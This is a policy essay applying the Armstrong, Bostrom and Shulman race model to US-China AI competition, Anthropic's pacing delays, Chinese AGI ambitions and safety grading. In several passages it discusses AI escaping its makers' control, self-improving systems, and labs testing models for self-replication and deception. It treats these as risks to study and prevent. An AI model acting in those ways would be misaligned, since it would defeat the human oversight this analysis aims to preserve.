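*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of how competition affects caution. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

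Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower stays behind, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is also what it can then expect to get. Overtaking pays only if

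s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. The paper gives the same formula.

| Lead (Δ) | Follower's enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the top row, staying behind is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the follower, and overtaking is worth just under 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 and staying behind only 0.3, so the leader would lose the race. Doubling the lead cuts the risk from 60% to 20%, and so does halving the follower's enmity.

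The formula does not include nationality, so under it China and the United States would take equal care if each had the same lead over equally hostile rivals. An argument that one would be more reckless has to rest on something else, such as differences in their laws or in what their engineers believe about the danger.

The paper's most surprising result is that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both capabilities are public. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows that it has to hurry, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would decide who wins.

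Public rankings of American and Chinese models may therefore do some harm when the race is close. But the result is an average over many possible races, and a developer that doesn't know it is far ahead may hurry unnecessarily. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a careless runner-up does no harm. It also assumes that each team's capabilities are fixed, so no team can steal a rival's AI or learn from it. It treats safety as a level that each team picks for itself, whereas real safety research produces methods that other developers can copy. The teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, which no real developer does. The model covers only the chance of losing control of AI, not what a leader might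 do with AI that it does control.

### How large a lead is enough

The paper measures the lead in the same units as safety, so Δ = 1 is a lead that a follower could not close even by dropping every precaution. Suppose development takes T months longer with complete safety than with none. A lead of L months is then Δ = L/T, and the leader can maintain complete safety only if L is at least e × T.

Estimates of T differ widely. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very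 small would require many years of slowdown.

The table shows the safety level a leader could maintain if the follower thought losing was as bad as a disaster (e = 1). The 18 months and 60 months are invented figures chosen to fit Amodei's view and Lifland's. Seven months is the average Chinese lag according to Epoch AI, and 12 to 24 months is the lead Anthropic hopes the United States can secure.

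| Time that complete safety takes | 7-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.39 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 60 months | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The lead Anthropic wants would cover most or all of the work if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, even a 24-month lead would leave a 60% chance of disaster. Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China, since no lead it could plausibly get would be long enough. The table assumes that every month adds the same amount of safety. The early months might well add more, which would make a short lead more valuable than it appears in the table.

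A lead of the same length may also be less useful for safety than it used to be. The nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a seven-month lead covers roughly twice as much progress as it did then, so safety researchers have more to check in the same time, though AI may speed up their work too.

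Nobody in Washington seems to have a figure in mind for how large the lead should be, and Qian infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Qian thinks the problem is partly psychological, because people who fear losing to China treat each Chinese strength as another reason to wait. One way they propose to widen the lead is to speed up American AI development, including through recursive self-improvement. That might work, but the systems that the extra time was supposed to make safe would also arrive sooner.

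### How much of the lead American companies have spent

Amodei's September essay asked AI companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and asked their governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law to require risk assessments and outside testing and to limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still opposed a pause, because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

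Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay substantial because American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

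The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. That is about 1% of a seven-month lead, whereas six weeks would be about a fifth. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate comes from the group's own model of AI progress, which is necessarily speculative, but delaying one training run by six weeks doesn't delay everything a company does by six weeks.

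Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period: for 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company did this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The waiting period therefore has a larger effect than the training delay, even though it sounds shorter, because it applies again with every new model.

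The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether the training delay was much of a sacrifice. No outsider saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides for itself when it has done enough safety work. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month to protect its models from theft. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its stock-market listing. These points show that the delay is hard to verify, but they don't show that it is fake, and the post accepts that a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Time spent preventing theft is also useful in itself, because theft is one of the quickest ways for a Chinese developer to catch up.

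Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This delayed the model's release, but a company can keep using a model internally before releasing it. After Anthropic temporarily changed its pace in the summer, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and better controls.

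No Chinese developer has had a lead it could use to take more care, so there is no comparable Chinese record. Z.ai's delay in publishing GLM-5.3's parameters, like Anthropic's delay with Mythos, only held back a finished model.

### Whether American companies mainly race each other

In the public version of the model, how much care the leader takes depends on its lead over the team in second place. If that team is another American company, the gap with China may not matter.

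The paper assumes every team has the same enmity, but its formula is easy to extend to teams with different enmities. Each follower limits the leader's safety to Δ/e, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese rival is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1. The American rival's limit is 0.2 and the Chinese rival's is 0.4, so the leader's safety can be at most 0.2, and doubling the lead over China to 0.8 would not change that. If the two American companies stopped racing each other, the leader's safety could rise to 0.4, and only then would a longer lead over China raise it further.

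Amodei's figures are consistent with this, since he puts American companies closer to each other than to China. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. In June it promised to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. A month later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted on his blog (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone.

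Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says it works best for the company in front. The model leaves out this kind of imitation, so it may be too pessimistic. But Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

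American companies would need the government's help to slow down together. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without it. So far President Trump has refused to slow the industry down.

### China as an argument against regulation

After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all said they supported slowing down. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a call broadcast at a conference that the danger was "a hoax" (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details, and suggested that winning would help with the risks (Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China" (WYSO's *Trump downplays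 calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. He also said that they were partly worried about being sued. His advice is hard to reconcile with Johnson's warning. If an American slowdown would let China win the race, it would do so whether the leading companies chose it or Congress ordered it. If the companies can safely slow down on their own, competition with China is a weak reason to leave the decision to them.

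In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, traces through several years of American policy the argument that the United States must give up AI regulation to beat China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to beat China, but the ban did not become law. OpenAI said in a submission to the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a burst of faster development would produce a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers down a lot, and that being ahead without safeguards would make the country safer.

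Abiri rejects all three assumptions, with mixed success. To show that leads don't last, he notes that the gap between American and Chinese performance fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, but small differences in test scores can hide a lag of several months. He also argues that good rules can help innovation, drawing largely on research into environmental regulation. That may be true of audits or clear liability rules, but it doesn't justify pacing, which is meant to slow companies down. His strongest objection, to the last assumption, is that a country gains little security by being first to build a system it can't control.

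Estimates of the American lead also suggest that the United States could adopt some regulation without falling behind China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers recover about half of that through distillation. For that reason, ChinaTalk thinks a six-month delay to American releases might hardly change the gap. Limits on American compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. However, the evidence on distillation is thin, and delaying releases doesn't slow research inside companies.

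China's main effect on American AI safety may therefore be political. Chinese developers usually trail the leader by more than its American rivals do, but fear of China makes Washington less willing to help American developers slow down together.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual reasons for racing are actually reasons not to race. Racing at great risk makes sense only if the winner gains something enormous, such as a decisive strategic advantage. But an AI that could overpower every rival state could probably also overpower its makers if they lost control of it, so hurrying becomes more dangerous as the potential gain grows. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued against racing that year, in *Against Racing to AGI*.

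*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) extends Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's earlier case, adding that the United States might race and lose, and that a race could lead to war. It recommends that the United States work on safety both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem set on.

How convincing this is depends on the numbers. Suppose that without a race the United States has a 60% chance of leading and the chance of losing control is 20%, while racing raises America's chance of leading to 90%. Suppose also that an American leader that keeps control wastes 10% of the future's value and a Chinese leader wastes 25%. The expected loss without a race is then

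0.20 + 0.80 × (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25) ≈ 0.33

Racing gives a better result only if the chance of losing control stays below about 24%. But if a Chinese leader would waste 80% of the future's value, racing is worthwhile until that chance reaches about 40%. These figures are invented, but they show that racing isn't always self-defeating. Someone who expects a Chinese-led future to be terrible can agree with critics that racing is dangerous and still want to race.

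In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, analysed the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both were careful. The race model shows when this happens. Suppose two equally capable developers can each be careful (s = 1) or hurry (s = 0.6). If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the expected value to one of them.

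| What the two developers do | Value if e = 0.5 | Value if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| It hurries and its rival is careful | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It is careful and its rival hurries | 0.30 | 0 |
| Both hurry | 0.45 | 0.30 |

With e = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma. With e = 0.5, a developer does best by being careful as long as its rival is careful too, so the two sides mainly need trust. But this holds only if they can't reduce safety in small steps. A developer that lowered its safety from 1 to 0.99 would win the race at almost no extra risk, and its rival would then be tempted to go slightly lower. An agreement would therefore need a way to detect small violations as well as large ones.

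Supporters of an American lead reasonably reply that an American pause would not stop Chinese research. Amodei also believes that, with the right choices, developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, and wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Lifland thinks the United States should pause now, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed because Beijing was determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

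Even if pacing didn't shrink the lead, it would also delay benefits such as medical cures and cheap robotic labour, as Fist and Khan point out in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They recommend preparing to slow down before deciding whether to do it.

### If the leader is Chinese and the follower American

In the race model, the leader's caution depends on the follower's enmity, meaning how much the follower would mind losing. Beijing's enmity therefore matters most when an American developer leads, and vice versa.

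Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away suggests that American enmity is very high, with e close to 1. If Chinese leaders minded losing only half as much as American leaders do, an American developer with a lead of 0.2 could maintain a safety level of 0.4, while a Chinese developer with the same lead could maintain only 0.2. A Chinese lead would then be more dangerous even if Chinese engineers were as careful as American ones. This difference disappears if Chinese leaders mind losing as much as American leaders do.

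A Chinese lead would also be harder to keep, because it would probably start out short and the American follower would have far more compute. If the Americans were three months behind but moved 25% faster, they would catch up in a year. A Chinese developer that expected this would have little time to spend on safety. The race model misses this effect because it treats capabilities as fixed.

If the United States fell behind, Washington would probably become even less willing to regulate. Johnson already uses the threat of losing to argue against new rules while the country is ahead, and that argument would become much stronger. American companies might then cut back on safety to catch up, and their AI could escape control even if the leading Chinese developer's did not.

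In China, too, companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba compete with one another, so the leading Chinese company might rush to stay ahead of the others, whatever American companies were doing. The Chinese government might find it easier than the US government does to make its companies slow down together, but it would have reason to do so only if it worried more about losing control of AI than about losing the lead.

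## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The pressure on whoever leads depends on how badly the follower wants to win. Americans who describe a race usually mean that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries. China may instead be trying to catch up with American models, or to spread useful AI through its economy. Its companies may also want superintelligence more than its government does.

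A government racing for superintelligence would probably concentrate scarce chips in a few large projects, hide its best work and postpone other priorities. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A secret programme could go unnoticed, but one large enough to overtake American companies would need a great many chips, which are hard to hide in a country that is short of them.

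### What Beijing plans and pays for

China's main AI policy is the AI+ initiative, which its cabinet, the State Council, published in August 2025. Officials want AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu points out that the policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's compute. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that many countries can benefit from at once. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) describes officials as intent on getting AI widely used at home in ways they can monitor and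 steer.

China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore pathways" to AGI. Liu thinks the cautious wording shows that Beijing has not committed to any approach. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and in 2017 that was a safe reading. But Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this time the term probably does mean AGI, because the new plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, however. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in the idea but not convinced that AGI will change everything.

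Xi Jinping's statements fit that description. In January 2026 he compared AI to the industrial revolution and called for a "whole-of-nation" effort, but he also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). Earlier spending had left computing power idle in national data centres, and the authorities had begun selling the surplus. A leader who expected superintelligence within two years would more likely have used that computing power to develop it.

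The Chinese state spends heavily on AI. Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting, says that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and that the government and state banks pledged hundreds of billions more in 2025. The $184 billion averages less than $8 billion a year. The summary also reports that Xi gives priority to practical uses in factories, hospitals and classrooms, partly because China's population is ageing and shrinking.

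Some specialists think this picture is too reassuring. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argues that Beijing considers AGI both attainable and necessary. In its account, the state builds computing centres and funds research, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the breakthroughs into products. This shows that China has a system that could pursue AGI, but part of the evidence that Beijing wants AGI is a speech by Alibaba's chief executive, which is better evidence of the company's aims than of the government's.

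The Party has recently begun to discuss superintelligence as a danger. In November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

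### What the companies want

DeepSeek has wanted to build AGI from early on. Its mission statement includes the phrase "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity" and does not mention competition, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces a 2024 interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng. Two years later, Liang told investors that he still put AGI ahead of profit and that computing power was the company's biggest constraint (The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*).

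Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in a 2025 speech, saying that AGI now appeared inevitable and would lead to superintelligence. He was the first head of an established Chinese technology giant to say so explicitly, according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*.

Z.ai has made the clearest commitment. On July 11, 2026, its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a letter that AGI was the final goal and short-term profit was incidental. 华尔街见闻's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) reprinted the letter in Chinese. Tang announced a two-year plan, called "Touch High", to try to build models that train themselves and can rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment. He also called the move from AGI to superintelligence irreversible, according to etnet's *智譜創始人唐傑︰未來兩年戰略性投入四大核心引擎*.

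In his letter, Tang argues that superintelligence could arrive even if no single model became smarter than a person. If the number of human-level AIs that computers could run grew tenfold each year, there would be 100 million after five years. (This implies a starting number of 1,000.) OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, a Korean column on the letter, reports that he took the calculation from a Google DeepMind paper. Tang thinks these AIs would together amount to a superintelligence because they could effortlessly copy what they learned to one another. He also suspects that American companies are building clusters of one or two million chips so that models can train themselves.

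Moonshot has been less explicit. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, gave a keynote in January at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Z.ai co-hosted, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Moonshot's products are better evidence of its ambitions. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which suggests the company wants to build more than small, practical tools, and it is also investing heavily in agents that write software.

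Company heads have commercial reasons to talk about AGI. Tang sent his letter three days after early shareholders in Z.ai became free to sell their first shares. But the same is true of American executives, and what Chinese developers build suggests they are at least partly serious about AGI.

Many Chinese researchers, according to Qian, believe that human-level intelligence requires "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots. An AI that has to move objects around improves more slowly than one that only rewrites software, so this route would allow more time to notice problems. But Chinese developers are following the software route too. MiniMax said in February that AI wrote 80% of its newly committed code. Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days and fed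 its agents' experience back into training. Neither organisation called this recursive self-improvement, and Qian warns that analysts who search Chinese documents for that phrase will miss the work.

### Where the race story comes from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, has made the best-known case against the idea that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. He concludes, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that this idea was constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". In a later paper, Liu, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others trace how American companies used it. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg warned senators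 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. By 2024 a congressional commission on China was recommending that the United States start a Manhattan Project for AGI.

These examples are good reasons to distrust the companies' claims, but a self-interested claim can still be true. Altman made his claim years too early, but DeepSeek and Z.ai now say they are building AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay was already circulating in 2025, before Tang's letter and the *Qiushi* article. He also accepts, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might one day let whoever is ahead keep their advantage indefinitely. If Chinese leaders came to believe that, they would have the same reason to race as American leaders.

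Chinese sources also describe rivalry. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), an essay on AI and world order, describes an escalating "model race" and countries competing to seize the high ground. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of the contest with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). But the idea that one country will cross a finish line and win everything is mostly missing. 周's essay gives as much attention to electricity, cheap open models and international rules as to whose model ranks highest. Kyle Chan similarly argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) that chip shortages and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways, including on efficiency and adoption.

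### Choices that would slow a racer down

The strongest evidence that China is not racing at full speed is that Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200, the Nvidia chip that Washington had agreed to sell. Chinese developers badly needed computing power, but Beijing preferred to protect the market for Chinese chips. Self-reliance is at the centre of the five-year plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting*, so Beijing may believe that the contest will last long enough for Chinese chipmakers to catch up. Even so, the decision suggests that Beijing did not expect the next two years to be decisive.

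By the same standard, the US government is not racing consistently either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government determined to win would not have offered China the H200 chip.

Court rulings that protect workers are weaker evidence that China is not racing, because they place no limits on what developers can train. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou ruled that employers must offer training, reasonable reassignment and compensation before they lay people off because of AI, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). The Chinese government has publicised rulings of this kind. They make it more expensive to replace people and so reduce what companies will pay for AI. They also show that Beijing will accept slower adoption to avoid unrest, even though adoption is its main goal. Chen Deli of DeepSeek has voiced the underlying worry about job losses. He told a conference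 in November 2025 that AI could eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years, and urged AI companies to warn the public which would go first.

In 2025 private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1. Private figures understate China's effort because the state pays for more of it. Adding $56 billion, one of the higher estimates of Chinese government spending on AI that year, brings the Chinese total to about $68 billion, still less than a quarter of American private investment alone.

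The comparison is also going out of date quickly. By November 2026 DeepSeek had raised roughly 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in its latest funding round, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). That is more than all the private investment counted for China in 2025, and it came only months after the company's June round. The new shareholders include the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT (The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*). Investors are now willing to fund a Chinese attempt at AGI, though the ratio may not have changed much, because American companies have also raised more money since 2025.

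### Whether Beijing is quiet because it lacks chips

If China can't win a race to superintelligence, it has good reason to say it isn't in one. Qian suspects that the shortage of chips helped shape Chinese ideas about AGI. If the shortest route to AGI requires huge amounts of compute, Chinese developers are at a disadvantage, but a route through robotics would favor China's strength in manufacturing. Qian thinks sincere belief, government priorities and the chip shortage have reinforced one another. If so, more chips could change Chinese beliefs about AGI as well as budgets.

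Beijing has shown that it can react quickly. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the Chinese government pushed domestic companies to match the model's ability to find security flaws, according to Mint. In August Z.ai said that it had done so. When American executives called for a slowdown the next month, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Chinese engineers told Mint that the end of the world seemed a distant worry when they were still months behind. China seems to be racing to catch up, which it would also have to do if it wanted to overtake the United States.

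Anthropic writes that the People's Liberation Army is buying Chinese commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles and help with hacking. The consultant Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. These claims could both be true, because an army can use a model without directing the company that made it, especially if the model is free to download. American forces also use commercial AI. Military demand gives Beijing a reason to want better models, but coordinating vehicles does not require superintelligence.

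Distillation is ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. Chinese developers would copy American models whether they wanted to reach superintelligence first or just to sell a good product cheaply.

The H200 decision suggests that a shortage of chips is not the only reason for Beijing's restraint. If officials were only waiting for chips, they would probably have taken the ones on offer. The main complication is that they may have turned them down to avoid depending on a supply that Washington could cut off again.

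### If Beijing is not racing, or not yet

China's government does not appear to be racing for superintelligence now, though some leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and Z.ai expects to go beyond that. The government helps these companies and wants their models to match American ones. How Beijing would react to a change in its position matters most for American policy.

If Beijing mostly reacts to what Americans do, American haste could create the rival that Washington fears. The response to Mythos is one example, and Liu reports another. In the summer of 2025, the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it much harder for people in China to argue for safety measures. Triolo thought Beijing might even act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close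 to AGI.

Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from China's late start. He expected the Party to recognize the importance of AGI eventually and then become a formidable competitor, so he wanted the United States to build its lead first. There is some historical support for his view. China developed its own nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts, and its own satellite navigation system after a crisis over Taiwan in 1996. The bomb took about four years from the Soviet withdrawal, but the navigation system took more than 20 years to cover the whole world. Advanced chipmaking may be closer to the navigation system, because China has been trying to master it for years.

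Nor does restraint from behind say much about how Beijing would behave in front. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it would race hard for superintelligence if it had the lead. A government of that kind might still look restrained while it was short of chips, say with a probability of 80%, and a government with no such ambition might look restrained with a probability of 95%. Seeing restraint then lowers the 50% only to

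(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

A choice that requires a sacrifice is more informative. If a government racing to superintelligence had only a 30% chance of turning down the H200, and one that wasn't racing had a 70% chance, the refusal would lower the probability that China is racing from 46% to about 27%. All these probabilities are invented, and someone who thinks Beijing was protecting its chipmakers for a longer race would set the 30% and 70% much closer together.

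If American developers slowed down tomorrow, the Chinese state would therefore probably not rush to overtake them. It might be more inclined to race if a Chinese developer had already taken the lead, because it would have just seen that winning was possible.

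## How Chinese and American developers test and safeguard their models

A company that builds transformative AI in the next few years will probably rely on the safety practices it already has. The leading American developers test their models more thoroughly than Chinese developers and publish far more about the results. But American models have caused the most serious known accidents, and one large American company, xAI, is rated lower for safety than two Chinese rivals.

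### What developers publish

A careful developer checks before releasing a frontier model whether it could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It reports the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Some developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out in advance what test results would lead them to add protections or hold a model back.

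Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, according to a 2025 count that Anthropic cites, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the December 2025 system card for DeepSeek's V3.2 model did not mention safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private. The article says V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but raises the concern that nobody would notice when a later model became dangerous.

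The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives more recent grades. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and asked seven experts to grade them. On a scale from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A), Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) came next, ahead of xAI (0.65). DeepSeek scored 0.47, above only the French company Mistral (0.33).

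All five American companies had published safety frameworks, and none of the three Chinese ones had. The reviewers thought the Chinese grades mostly reflected China's regulations rather than the companies' own choices. They called it "complete passivity" to leave the most extreme risks to the government.

The five American companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese companies about 0.7, but the difference is much larger in some areas than in others. The table shows each country's average in each area, with letter grades converted to numbers. These averages are rough because letter grades are rounded and there are only eight companies.

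| Area | American average | Chinese average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The American advantage almost disappears under "current harms", which covers models' safety benchmark scores and the real-world damage they have done. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C− there, close behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta. xAI got an F, partly because people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors. American companies are more exposed to lawsuits and investigative reporting, so reviewers know more about the harm their products do.

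The index has other weaknesses as a comparison of countries. It relies mainly on public information, so a company that tests in private looks the same as one that doesn't test. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Z.ai answered the questionnaire, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not. The index also covers only three Chinese companies, while *Red Lines* (2026), an American think tank's assessment of Chinese AI, counts at least seven developers with strong open-weight systems.

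Even the best frameworks leave a lot out. Researchers scored 12 of them on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

### Signs of change in China

Much of China's testing for extreme risks happens outside the companies that build its leading models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has worked with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI on a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which development or use should stop. In 2025 the laboratory tested models in seven areas, including biological weapons, self-replication and deception, and found that none had crossed a red line. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the work in February with more detailed tests in five areas, including hacking and persuasion.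 An index of companies gives Chinese developers no credit for this work. They may be able to use it, but the laboratory can't stop DeepSeek from releasing a model.

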